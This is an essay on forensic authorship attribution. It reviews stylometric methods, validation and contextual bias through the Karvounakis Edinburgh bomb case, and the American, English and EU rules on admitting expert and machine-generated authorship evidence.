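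A neural model can attribute texts accurately by relying on their topics rather than the author's style. On news articles, a version of LUAR trained further on unmasked texts had an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.71 for LambdaG. Masking the content words reduced LUAR's accuracy to 0.58. On forum posts chosen so that topics differed, LUAR had an accuracy of only 0.61 even with every word unmasked, against 0.87 for LambdaG. Part of the fall after masking may come from LUAR's original training on unmasked text, but the results suggest that much of its advantage on news came from what people wrote about.

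Counting features does not guarantee a clear explanation either. The four-character sequence "f th" occurs in "if the", where it reflects grammar, and in "grief therapy", where it reflects topic, so a count of it mixes the two. A clear explanation also does not make a method reliable. Anyone could look at a cusum chart, but the method was unreliable.

Grant therefore wants both an error rate and reasons that a jury can follow. In *PS v LP*, an English case about a disputed will, the judge dismissed heavily computational evidence. Grant thinks this was partly because the expert could not explain the outcome. One solution he discusses is for a linguist to analyse the texts as well, with the program as a check or a starting point. If the linguist's and the program's results disagreed, the evidence would probably never reach the court.

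That arrangement would stop some false matches. But the linguist's reasons don't explain how the program reached its result, and treating agreement between the linguist and the program as two pieces of evidence would count the same texts twice. Neural models are easier to justify for generating leads. At trial, a method whose result the defence can examine and challenge in detail is preferable, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

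### What most stylometry still lacks

Few analysts work in the way Ishihara and Nini recommend. Cammarota and colleagues found that stylometry largely lacks a coherent probabilistic procedure, and they found no agreement on which features to count or which statistics to use. They also criticised the common reasoning that the smaller the distance between two texts, the more likely it is that one person wrote both. This reasoning ignores how often other people's texts are just as close.

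Like Cuellar, they want experts to report the strength of the evidence and leave the question of authorship to the court. They distrust machine learning for this purpose because a classifier names an author based only on the texts, while a court must consider all the evidence.

Claude-Alain Roten, one of the four authors, heads the stylometry company OrphAnalytics. The article declares no competing financial interests, although it argues for changes that would help courts accept stylometry. If anything, his interest makes the criticism more credible, since a company in this field gains little by admitting that a basic procedure is missing. He has publicly said that a match means one person most likely wrote both texts, which is the kind of conclusion the review advises experts against drawing.

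Researchers now have such procedures, as the Amazon experiment and LambdaG show. Casework has been slower to change. In 2022 Grant knew of no reported case about written texts in which an expert had used a numerical likelihood ratio.

### Validating the procedure

Grant proposes validating protocols, meaning the full sequence of steps from receiving the texts to wording the conclusion. Evidence that people generally have distinctive styles would not show that an analyst had chosen good features in a particular case. Researchers can't test a list of n-grams in advance, because each new set of texts produces a different list, but they can test the rule analysts use to find and weigh them.

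Each protocol would cover one type of problem. Grant suggests one for short messages with a small closed set of candidate authors and another for texts of 50 to 250 words, which would suit the warehouse email. A group of analysts would test each protocol on texts of known authorship, publish the error rates and revise the steps that caused mistakes.

The analyst would then test the method on material from the case, for example by holding back some of the five employees' messages and seeing whether the method attributes them correctly. If it can't tell Avery from Blake when the answer is known, the analyst should not use it on the email. The check is incomplete in an open set, where an unknown outsider may have sent the email, because the police have none of that person's writing.

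#### Is every case too particular?

Ishihara and colleagues accept that their requirements probably mean a separate validation for each case, with specially collected texts. Such texts can be hard to get. An analyst might persuade 50 warehouse workers to supply shift reports and complaints, but not genuine threats. The US Justice Department has raised a related objection about forensic science in general, giving the example of fingerprints, where error rates vary so much with the quality of the print that a single figure is of little use to a court.

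No test will reproduce a case exactly, but an expert who relies on experience has the same problem, because that experience also comes from other cases. If a text is so unusual that no one can test a method on similar texts, a confident opinion about who wrote it isn't justified.

Some differences from the case conditions matter less than others. LambdaG lost little accuracy when Yelp reviews served as reference texts for Amazon reviews. Earlier work by Ishihara found that texts from as few as 40 to 60 writers can separate authors almost as well as a large collection, although calibration needs more. Where data are scarce, statisticians can move the likelihood ratio towards 1 to reflect the uncertainty. Laboratories could also share collections for common types of case, and Grant proposes surveying practitioners to identify those types.

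An analyst still has to decide which texts are relevant, and one hired by one side may choose badly. Open software makes that choice easier to contest. Suppose the prosecution's expert reports a likelihood ratio of 50 for Avery, using office workers as comparison writers. If the defence repeats the analysis with warehouse workers and gets 3, the court can see that most of the apparent evidence against Avery came from the choice of comparison writers.

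## How analysts can limit bias within a case

Even a well-tested method leaves an analyst with many decisions, and knowing about the case can influence those decisions. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias. In August 2004, a London anti-terrorism officer telephoned Tim Grant about an anonymous document of about thirty pages. The officer said the police had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless they could prove he had written it. This gave Grant a strong reason to find a match but no information about the writing.

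Prosecutors charged the suspect, Dhiren Barot, on the language evidence alone, and he pleaded guilty before a jury could hear it. Grant still believes that Barot wrote the document, but Grant also thinks that he compromised his own analysis before he began it, and that his belief may be a lasting effect of bias.

Careful experts are susceptible to bias too. Grant describes an experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints that the examiners had already judged in real cases, but with a misleading story about where the prints came from. Some examiners contradicted their earlier decisions.

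Grant received the Karvounakis case in 2018 and eventually gave the decisive comparison to a colleague who did not know its background. Clarke and Grant describe all three analyses the police requested.

### A cautious profile

In January 2018, a park ranger found a home-made bomb in Princes Street Gardens in Edinburgh. The following month, the blog of a Mexican eco-extremist group called ITS published a claim of responsibility in English and Spanish, with a photograph of the inside of the bomb. The police asked Grant whether the writing could help identify the author.

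Because the investigation was secret, Grant had to work alone and mostly without online tools. He doesn't read Spanish and could not consult colleagues who did. He translated short phrases back and forth and concluded that the English version came first. Mistakes such as "nichilistically" suggested that the writer was not a native speaker. He found no sign of Spanish influence but could not identify the writer's first language, and he told the police how uncertain he was. The investigation then stalled for two years.

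A reviewer of Clarke and Grant's article, who already knew that the suspect was Greek, later pointed out that the "ch" in "nichilistically" matches the Greek spelling and might have suggested a Greek author. The Italian word for a nihilist, *nichilista*, has the same "ch", so in 2018 the clue would have fitted at least two languages.

### A weak comparison and a search warrant

In 2020, Europol and the Greek police helped Police Scotland identify Karvounakis, a Greek living in Edinburgh with links to an eco-anarchist group. To compare the blog posts with the website of Karvounakis's band, Grant used a simple program to list single words and two- and three-word sequences, then looked for rare ones that occurred in both. He warned that the blog posts and the website differed in genre.

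A Scottish court can grant a search warrant on reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Clarke and Grant distinguish two reasons why evidence may meet only the lower standard. A well-tested method may give a modest result, or an analyst may have to use a method whose reliability is in doubt.

The difference matters for a warrant. If the other evidence gives a suspect a 10 per cent chance of being the author, a well-tested comparison with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises this to 25 per cent. But the best programs in the PAN competitions did little better than guessing when the texts were from different genres. If a comparison finds shared rare phrases for 55 per cent of true authors and 45 per cent of other people, finding them raises the probability only to 12 per cent. Nobody had measured these rates for Grant's comparison, so the court could not know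 whether it raised the probability by more than that.

Grant was also not blind at this stage, because he knew whom the police suspected and had already read the claim. He checked that the shared phrases were rare elsewhere on the blog, but the check against other Greek speakers came only later.

The warrant is still defensible because the police had other evidence. A forensic meteorologist thought that a cloud in a picture on the band's website matched one on the ITS blog. That evidence did not depend on the suspect's writing style, so the two findings supported each other. A search can also clear a suspect, although it is a serious intrusion for someone innocent. A weak style comparison can reasonably add to existing suspicion if the court also hears the analyst's warnings, but it should not justify a search by itself.

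### A second linguist

The police found much more writing on Karvounakis's devices, including texts from two online magazines called *Paroxysm of Chaos*. There was strong evidence that he had compiled both magazines under the pen name Archegonos. But the police did not find the claim of responsibility on his devices, so they still needed evidence that he had written it.

By then Grant had worked with the investigators for more than three years and no longer considered himself independent. He asked another linguist, Isobelle Clarke, to make the comparison. He told her nothing about what had happened and gave her the material in a fixed order:

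1. She received the magazines and looked for habits that recurred in Archegonos's texts and distinguished him from the other contributors.
2. Grant told her that the writer's first language might be Greek and asked her to check whether that could explain the habits.
3. Only after she had finished did he give her the claim.

If Clarke had read the claim first, she might have noticed a striking phrase and searched Archegonos's texts for it, paying less attention to the differences. An analyst who starts with the threatening email in the warehouse case could make the same mistake with Avery's use of "but".

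In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe an earlier case in which they also divided the work between two analysts. Grant recommends a version in which a case manager deals with the police or the defence and decides whether the texts are good enough to analyse. That decision also needs protection from bias, because an expert who has just heard about a brutal crime will want to help. The case manager then passes the texts to a case analyst, if possible without revealing which side hired them. The analyst fixes the list of distinguishing features using only the known writing, tests it on known texts that the manager held back, and receives the questioned text last. Grant had worked this way in about twenty cases by 2022.

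### A line-up for texts

Clarke adapted the impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published in 2014. The method tests whether the questioned text is closer to the suspect's writing than to the writing of comparison writers, called "impostors."

Suppose an analyst compares the warehouse email with texts by Avery and nine comparison writers. The program selects half of the features at random and, using only those features, finds the person whose writing is closest to the email. It repeats this 100 times with a new random selection each time. If Avery comes first in 80 rounds, the score is 80 per cent. If all ten people wrote equally like the sender, Avery would come first in about ten rounds. The random selections guard against a match that depends on a single habit. If Avery resembled the sender only in using "but", Avery would tend to win only in the roughly half of rounds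 that included that word.

The score depends heavily on the other nine writers, just as the result of a police line-up depends on who stands beside the suspect, so it is not an 80 per cent probability that Avery wrote the email. Clarke and Grant give the example of a witness who describes a dark-skinned man and then sees only one in the line-up. The witness will probably choose him whether or not he is guilty.

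Comparison writers therefore need to resemble the suspect in several ways:

- **Community:** "I am a nihilist" would be unusual in most people's writing, but less so in an eco-extremist magazine.
- **Genre:** If Avery's sample is full of angry messages and everyone else's consists of shift reports, Avery may win simply because the email is angry. If only the comparison writers' texts are angry, the method may miss Avery even if Avery is the sender.
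- **First language:** "Nichilistically" looks like a personal quirk beside texts by native English speakers. Among Greek speakers, it may be a common mistake.

Koppel and Winter suggested several sources of comparison texts, including internet searches for words taken from both the questioned text and the suspect's writing. Later researchers searched only for words typical of the suspect, so that the comparison writers would resemble that person more closely. The Karvounakis case needed no search because Karvounakis had filled his magazines with other people's anarchist writing, including poems, letters and claims of responsibility. The investigators therefore did not choose the comparison writers and could not pick ones who made him stand out.

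### What the comparison found

The claim had 1,864 words, and Clarke had 25,173 words of known writing by Archegonos. She counted sequences of one to five words. For each pair of texts, she divided the number of shared sequences by the combined length of the two texts. For example, one anonymous text and one by Archegonos shared 249 two-word sequences and totalled 9,673 words, which gives 25.74 shared sequences per 1,000 words. For each sequence length, she ranked the pairs from 1 to 465, and then she took the median of each pair's five ranks. She did not use random selections of features, because she and Grant wanted a method that a jury could follow.

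The two most similar magazine texts were both by Archegonos. Clarke then added the claim and looked for the texts closest to it.

| Text compared with the claim | Rank among all pairs |
|---|---|
| Archegonos, text 8 | 16 |
| Archegonos, text 2 | 30 |
| Unsigned text 4 | 35 |
| Wolfi Landstreicher, text 2 | 45 |

The two texts closest to the claim were both by Archegonos, which supports the attribution. But their lead is not large, and one unsigned text came closer to the claim than any of his other known texts. He may have written some of the unsigned texts, but Clarke left them out of his known writing because she could not be sure.

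Clarke also counted sequences that the claim shared with only one side of the comparison.

| Length of sequence | In the claim and Archegonos's texts only | Of these, in at least two of his texts | In the claim and other contributors' texts, but not his |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 40 | 31 | 80 |
| 2 words | 141 | 55 | 150 |
| 3 words | 97 | 37 | 67 |
| 4 words | 19 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 words | 3 | 0 | 2 |
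| Total | 300 | 125 | 313 |

The 125 sequences that recurred in his texts included "devours", "the human animal" and "I am a nihilist". One habit can count several times because a long sequence contains shorter ones, so these are not 125 separate pieces of evidence. For example, "I am a nihilist" contains "am a nihilist" and "a nihilist".

The other contributors together shared slightly more sequences with the claim than Archegonos did. Clarke and Grant give this overlap little weight, partly for the good reason that those sequences were more common in large collections of general English. They also note that no other single author shared as many as Archegonos, but this is much less persuasive because he had about four times as much text as any of them. If shared sequences rose in proportion to length, the other contributor with the longest text would share about 76 for every 300 that Archegonos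 shared. Clarke also could not check whether the other contributors' sequences were lasting habits, because only one of those contributors had more than one text.

None of the sequences found only in the claim and Archegonos's texts appeared in a collection of English written by Greek learners. But the collection consists of student essays, which would rarely contain phrases like "the human animal" whatever the writer's first language. The check is therefore better at ruling out that the sequences are ordinary Greek-English expressions than that they are expressions used by Greek anarchists.

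### How the prosecution ended

Police arrested Karvounakis in June 2021, according to The Independent's *Eco-terrorist jailed after planting nail ‘bomb’ in Edinburgh tourist hotspot*. Police Scotland's *35 year old man convicted of terrorist offence* (2022) records that he pleaded guilty on 19 January 2022 to possessing items for a terrorist purpose. Four weeks later, Lord Braid sentenced him to eight years and four months in prison. The sentence would have been ten years without the guilty plea, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's *HMA v Nikolaos Karvounakis* (2022).

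Clarke and Grant write that the defendant pleaded guilty after seeing all the evidence, including theirs. They don't mention that his DNA was on adhesive tape from the bomb, as the Scottish prosecution service (COPFS) reported in *Man jailed after leaving explosive device in Edinburgh park*. The DNA evidence may have influenced his decision more than the language analysis did.

The judge referred to the claim that Karvounakis had "posted, or at least caused to be posted" online. Clarke and Grant take this as recognition of their findings, but the wording leaves open who wrote the text. The attribution was probably right, given the plea and the other evidence. But no jury heard the analysis, and as far as Clarke and Grant know, the defence did not hire a linguist to challenge it. One probable success also can't show how often the same procedure would implicate an innocent person.

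### The limits of blinding

Because of blinding, Clarke did not know about the bomb when she chose Archegonos's distinctive habits, so she could not have chosen them to fit the claim. But the magazines she read contained claims of responsibility for arson and other crimes, so she could have guessed what kind of case it was. Grant acknowledges this as a general difficulty, because analysts can often work out the story of a language case from its texts.

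Clarke also knew which writer was the suspect. A stricter procedure would label the contributors with letters and ask the analyst to identify each one's writing habits, then say whose were closest to those in the claim. The analyst would have no reason to favour one contributor. In this case, signatures and references in the texts might have made it difficult to hide the writers' identities completely. Grant, who knew the whole story, also helped to write the final report, so his knowledge could still have influenced its wording.

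Blinding also can't make up for writers missing from the comparison set. The other contributors' samples ranged from 240 to 6,353 words, and some of the contributors were dead, so analysts could use the samples to judge how distinctive a phrase was but could not treat the contributors as alternative suspects. If an ITS member with no text in the magazines had written the claim, Archegonos could still have ranked first. Clarke and Grant accept that a badly chosen set of comparison writers can exaggerate the resemblance to a suspect, and that they could not entirely avoid this risk.

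Blinding also doesn't provide an error rate. Versions of the impostors method won PAN competitions in 2013 and 2014, but Clarke's version used different comparison writers and different scoring, so those results don't validate it. Clarke and Grant reasonably argue that analysts have to adapt their methods to each case, but an adapted method needs its own test. They could have held back one text by Archegonos and one by Landstreicher, treated each as anonymous, and checked whether the ranking pointed to the right author.

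### Telling the defence about the leads

The prosecution disclosed Grant's 2018 profile to the defence as part of its "unused materials". If the police had charged a Spanish speaker, the defence could have used his finding that the claim showed no Spanish influence. In the United States, the defence may need a subpoena to obtain such a report. Clarke and Grant add that analysts who know the defence may read their work have to consider this when they choose techniques and word their conclusions, even if the police want only a lead.

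The same reasoning applies to machine-learning searches. Suppose a program ranks Blake first and Avery fourth, but the police investigate and charge Avery. The ranking is useful to Avery's lawyers because it shows that the program rated three other people's writing as closer to the sender's. The lawyers also need to know how many people the program compared and whether the police tried other settings or programs first. If the analyst followed Clarke's fixed order of work and dated each step, the defence could also check whether the analyst listed the features before seeing the questioned text.

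### Wording the conclusion

Clarke and Grant wrote that the probability of seeing the shared features was high if Karvounakis wrote the claim and low if someone else did. This follows the logic of a likelihood ratio without giving a number. They did not tell the court that he wrote the claim, which left that question to the jury.

But "low" could mean one in ten or one in 10,000, and Clarke and Grant had no measured rate to use instead. The probability also depends on who "someone else" is. It may be low for an ordinary English speaker and much higher for a Greek nihilist who reads the same blog.

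Experts often use "consistent with", which is a worse phrase because it leaves out how many other people's writing would fit equally well. The Law Society of Scotland's *Bad language* advises lawyers to question the phrase whenever it appears in an expert's report.

### When a person checks a program

In 2016, science advisers to the US president argued that objective, quantified methods are less open to bias than human judgment. Grant replies that people still make many of the decisions in a computational analysis, as Argamon has shown, and that each decision can introduce bias. An analyst who knows, for example, that the suspect is a terrorist can favour a result through the choice of features or comparison writers.

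A program's answer can also bias the person who checks it, because people tend to defer to machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an invented example, a program ranks an innocent person first in 20 out of 100 searches. A linguist who studies the texts before seeing the ranking might reject 12 of those 20 names, leaving eight mistakes. A linguist who sees the ranking first might reject only four, leaving 16, though the case file would record a human review in both situations.

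Grant discusses a scale by Swofford and Champod that describes how experts and programs can be combined. At the lower levels, the expert forms an opinion first and then uses the program as an optional aid or a compulsory check. At the next level, the program runs first and its result informs the expert's opinion. Above that, the program's result becomes the conclusion, with a person supervising or with nobody involved. For authorship evidence, the compulsory check is the safest, because the expert commits to an opinion before the program can influence it. The police also need a rule for disagreements, so that nobody can keep whichever answer points to the suspect.

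A second expert can reduce mistakes too, but only if they work independently. In the Mayfield fingerprint case, an expert for the defence agreed with the FBI's wrong identification. A reviewer who receives the first expert's conclusion along with the texts may be biased in the same way as one who sees the program's ranking.

### Professional codes

Analysts follow such procedures largely by choice. The field's international association, the IAFLL, has a code of ethical and professional conduct. IAFPA's *Guidance* lists this code among its resources for casework, along with British advice on cognitive bias. The Linguistic Society of America has circulated a draft code for linguists who work as legal consultants, according to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Code of ethics for forensic linguistics*.

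IAFPA's *Code of Practice* (2020) for experts who analyse recorded speech leaves several safeguards against bias optional. The code binds all IAFPA members and uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Members must act with integrity, fairness and impartiality, but the code only recommends that they consider their findings under each hypothesis and test methods on data like those in their cases. It also recommends review by a second analyst, but accepts that this may not always be possible. A member could therefore comply with all of these clauses while working alone and knowing every detail of the police's theory.

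Picornell (2023), a forensic linguist in private practice, argues that a profession needs more than good methods, and she wants the IAFLL to help regulate experts' conduct. A regulator could require analysts to keep a dated record of what they knew at each stage, which would let the defence check whether an analysis was really blind. But the IAFLL's rules would bind only its members, and the police can hire software companies whose staff are not members.

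## What courts and legislators require

A judge can stop an authorship expert from testifying, and American courts use one of two main tests to decide. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court rejected evidence from an early lie detector. It requires that a scientific method have gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Illinois and several other states still use versions of this test.

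In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts. Judges must now decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. They usually ask whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this duty to experts who rely on skill or experience, but let judges choose which of the five questions suit the case.

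Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the judge must find that the expert is qualified, that the testimony will help the jury, and that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Judge Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury to weigh.

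"More likely than not" refers to the reliability of the testimony, not to the chance that Avery wrote the email. A reliable method can still provide very weak evidence, as the well-matched Amazon test did.

### The warehouse email under Rule 702

Suppose prosecutors want an expert to use LambdaG, the grammar-based program, to compare the threatening email with Avery's shift reports. The program does well on the testing criterion because its developers tried it on twelve collections of texts and published the results. Its code is also available to other specialists.

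The error rate is harder to state, because the program wrongly matched between 4.5 and 25 per cent of different-author pairs, depending on the type of text. The lowest figure comes from chat logs, so an expert who gives the judge only that figure has not given an error rate for this case. There are also few standards to cite, and Grant's protocols for particular types of case are still mostly a proposal.

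Whether a method is generally accepted depends on how the judge defines it. Ainsworth and Juola report an emerging consensus that analysing common words is accurate, but Cammarota and colleagues found no agreement on which features to count. A judge could therefore find that specialists accept counting common words but not a particular program. This matters most in Frye states, where general acceptance is the test and a new program may fail it even if it makes fewer mistakes than the accepted method.

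The hardest requirement to meet is reliable application to the facts of the case. The prosecution would need test results from comparisons of short, angry emails with routine reports, as in this case. Without them, the judge has little basis for finding that a program that works on chat logs also works on these documents.

### What judges have decided

American courts considered stylistic evidence of authorship long before modern machine learning. In *United States v. Clifford*, a 1982 case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, prosecutors wanted to compare the spelling, abbreviations, syntax and paragraphing of the defendant's handwritten letters with those of block-printed threats. The trial judge excluded the letters, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 1983, allowing jurors to make the comparison themselves. The government had a linguist who used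 computer programs, but it never called him to testify. It acknowledged that the technique was then only an investigative aid and not a positive means of identification.

The leading ruling on expert testimony about authorship is *United States v. Van Wyk*. Prosecutors accused Roy Van Wyk of sending threats over six years and offered testimony from James Fitzgerald, the FBI agent who had compared Kaczynski's letters with the Unabomber's writings. Fitzgerald read 22 letters to get a "feel" for them. He then colour-coded their punctuation and spelling, threats, interesting phrases, and confusions such as "your" for "you're", and charted which uses were idiosyncratic. One habit was leaving out apostrophes or replacing them with commas or quotation marks. Two other law enforcement officers reviewed his results, but nobody outside the FBI did.

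In *United States v. Van Wyk*, Judge Bassler (2000) accepted that Fitzgerald, who had no degree in linguistics, had enough experience to testify. The judge found no known error rate, no recognised standard, no meaningful peer review and no rule for how much text an analyst needs. The government had cited only one publication on the method, by the linguist Gerald McMenamin, and Bassler could not tell whether it was "merely self-legitimized".

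Judge Bassler let Fitzgerald describe similarities between the letters and say how often he had seen each habit. Fitzgerald could not say who wrote the letters, or tell the jury about Van Wyk's history or the women who received them. Bassler objected that Fitzgerald was in effect arguing that "Van Wyk is the author because he is the aggressor". Blind analysis is meant to prevent this circular reasoning.

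The compromise stops an expert from overstating the conclusion, but it leaves jurors to work out how strong the evidence is. A list of fifteen shared habits may persuade them that one person wrote everything, even if many people have those habits. Fitzgerald also judged how rare a habit was from the documents he happened to have seen in his career, not from a sample of writing by people who might have written the threats. A tested likelihood ratio would have given the jury more information, also without naming the author.

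Ten years later, a court in Utah held a four-day hearing on Fitzgerald's analysis of three communications and three envelopes (Waddoups (2010), in *U.S. v. Zajac*). A serious challenge takes that much court time and requires a defence lawyer who can find and pay for an opposing expert.

Exclusion can also hurt defendants. Bassler cites *United States v. Salameh* (1999), in which men convicted of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing argued that an expert on linguistic style would have helped them. The court called the proposed testimony immaterial and speculative, and would not have admitted it.

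These rulings are inconsistent. Selznick (2025), in *Forensic Linguistics*, finds that courts only sometimes apply the Daubert questions to linguists, and that the choice has not depended on whether the linguist used a computer. Chaski, who developed computational methods for such cases, describes courts admitting authorship evidence, admitting part of it or excluding it. Dundon's *‘A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law’?* was the first attempt to trace all the American cases on expert analysis of style.

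Rulings on computational methods are even rarer. *PS v LP*, in which the judge dismissed such evidence, was a dispute over a will. Juola's stylometry supported the activist's asylum claim, which eventually succeeded, but that was not a criminal trial either. No published criminal ruling appears to assess a neural attribution model, so the first judge to consider one will have little precedent.

### A model for forensic science?

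Ainsworth and Juola view the field much more favourably. They argue that testing and error rates are the best guarantees of reliability, and that computational authorship analysis can serve as a model for other forensic disciplines in providing both.

Ainsworth and Juola start their argument with features that anyone can check. In "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the word "the" appears twice, and every competent analyst will count it twice. Researchers can separately test whether such counts identify authors by trying them on texts whose authors they know. Average word length works only moderately well, because most people are close to average and the same person uses longer words in a scientific article than in a letter to a cousin. Ainsworth and Juola note that there are more accurate methods, such as comparing how often each writer uses the 50 most common words.

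This approach matches the standard set by the US president's science advisers in 2016. They wanted evidence that a forensic method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and did not accept experience or professional codes as a substitute. Their report did not cover authorship analysis.

Ainsworth and Juola compare two imaginary experts invented by the law professor Lawrence Solan. Lucy uses an algorithm that gave the right answer in 88 per cent of tests. Lacy relies on 36 style markers and long experience but has never tested her method, so neither she nor the jury can know how accurate it is. She may be more accurate than Lucy, especially if she takes only easy cases, or she may be wrong most of the time.

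Lucy is clearly the better witness, but her 88 per cent could still mislead a jury. Suppose she is right 88 per cent of the time both when two texts have the same author and when they don't. A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7. If ten people, including Avery, were equally likely to have written the email, her match raises the probability that Avery wrote it from 10 per cent to only about 45 per cent.

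The main criticism is that Lucy's tests may not resemble the case. Cammarota and colleagues cite Efstathios Stamatatos, who organised several of the PAN competitions, for the view that controlled studies inevitably overestimate how well a method works. Such studies often use long texts on similar topics, while investigators often have very little text. Ainsworth and Juola also assume that most real cases have a closed set of possible authors, such as the people with access to one computer. That is sometimes true, but often it is only what the police believe. The choice of what to count is also subjective, so a method can be unsound even when the counting is correct, as cusum was.

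Selznick, by contrast, thinks untested experts still have a place. She would apply the Daubert questions to computational linguists and a more flexible version, based on *Kumho Tire*, to linguists who work by observation. But she also thinks linguists for each side could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Her example is a note from the 1932 Lindbergh baby kidnapping. The spellings "Mony", "anyding" and "gut" suggest a German speaker, but the writer spelled "indication" and "signature" correctly, so the simpler mistakes could be deliberate. Selznick also quotes Chaski's complaint that with the observational approach "it is always possible to find an alternative analysis".

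A lighter reliability test for linguists who work by eye would reward them for not measuring their mistakes. Judges can be flexible about how these experts demonstrate reliability, since even someone who works by eye can take a blind test on texts of known authorship. Ainsworth and Juola are right about what the law should demand, but their description of authorship analysis as a model for forensic science fits the best research and not yet most casework.

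### When a witness repeats a program's answer

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a detective who is not testifying as an expert might tell the jury that a program ranked Avery first. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog under the title *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no American evidence rule squarely prevents this. His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Language models can now name authors from a single text, so an officer could give similar testimony about who wrote a document.

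The federal committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. According to Furman, most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem that needed a rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that courts were already receiving such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

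In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The side offering the evidence would also have to give notice before trial.

The notes to the draft list what a judge should consider, and several points would matter in an authorship case:

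- whether the training data represent the population involved, which would be a difficult question if Avery had learned English as an adult;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- whether the system keeps records that allow someone to reproduce the result;
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can use the system.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude that answer. The prosecution could overcome this objection by showing how developers trained the system and proving that its error rate is low. Results from an unexplainable neural attribution model could therefore be admitted, but only if the model had been tested much better than most have been so far.

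The draft is unlikely to become law soon. The committee decided not to publish the revised version for comment, and in June its parent body sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the project, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported.

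Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. A detective could then repeat a chatbot's accusation, like a neighbour's, only if an exception applied. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, which is impossible with a program. Bellin's rule would still block the detective's testimony by default, but Rule 707 is better suited to deciding when to admit a tested program's output, because it addresses accuracy directly.

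In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an expert may not relay an absent analyst's statements as the basis for the expert's opinion if those statements were made for use in a prosecution. Grant recommends that one linguist manage the case and another compare the texts blind. Under that arrangement, American prosecutors should therefore expect to call the linguist who made the comparison.

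### England and Wales

English courts admit expert evidence if it gives jurors information outside their ordinary knowledge, comes from someone qualified and has a sufficiently reliable basis. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed putting a stricter reliability test into legislation. The government declined, but the senior judiciary put many of the Commission's proposed factors for judging reliability into the Criminal Practice Directions, which tell courts how to handle criminal cases.

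The directions tell judges to consider the quality of the expert's data, whether the methods were valid and appropriate for the particular case, the margin of uncertainty, how safe the expert's inferences are, and whether other specialists have reviewed the material. These factors overlap considerably with those in Daubert. A judge who applied them to the warehouse email would need to know how the program performs on short threats. English judges still have discretion, because the directions don't set a minimum error rate or require any particular kind of test.

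One factor in the directions is whether the expert had complete information and took account of everything relevant, including context. If courts read this too broadly, it conflicts with blind analysis. A lawyer could use it to criticise Isobelle Clarke for not knowing about the Edinburgh bomb. The sensible answer is that the bomb was irrelevant to whether two texts shared the same habits of language. Clarke did take account of the writers' genres and first languages, which were relevant.

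The Criminal Procedure Rules also require the side calling an expert to disclose anything it knows of that might reasonably undermine the expert's reliability or impartiality. That should include a failed validation test, or an earlier case in which the same expert named the wrong person.

Parliament also gave the Forensic Science Regulator legal powers in 2021, and the regulator's first statutory code of practice took effect in October 2023. The code requires laboratories to validate their methods and control contextual bias, but only for the activities it covers, in fields such as DNA, fingerprints and digital forensics. Identifying an author from language doesn't appear to be one of those activities, so someone who compares texts for the police probably doesn't have to follow the code.

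Courts may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible, so adding authorship analysis to the list would not by itself exclude weak evidence. It would give defence lawyers a written standard to compare an expert's work with, and that standard would apply to software companies as well as linguists.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has no common test for expert evidence in criminal trials, which remains a matter for each country. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems instead. An annex to the act lists uses that count as high-risk, including five kinds of system for law enforcement:

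- those that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- lie detectors and similar tools;
- those that evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- those that assess the risk that someone will offend, or assess personality or past criminal behaviour;
- those that profile people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime.

Authorship attribution is not on this list by name, so its status depends on how the police use it. A program that infers a writer's age or health probably counts as profiling. One that checks whether a suspect wrote a disputed confession evaluates the reliability of evidence. A program that compares the warehouse email with Avery's messages is harder to classify, because it produces new evidence instead of evaluating evidence the police already have. Avery's lawyers could argue that it is profiling, since it automatically analyses Avery's personal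 data to assess how Avery behaves.

Large author searches may fall under another part of the annex, which includes systems that identify people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. Data protection law requires that biometric data allow unique identification, which is the hardest condition for a style embedding to meet. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, but the characteristics in the act's preamble, such as gait, voice and keystrokes, all involve the body. Courts could rule either way on whether author searches are covered.

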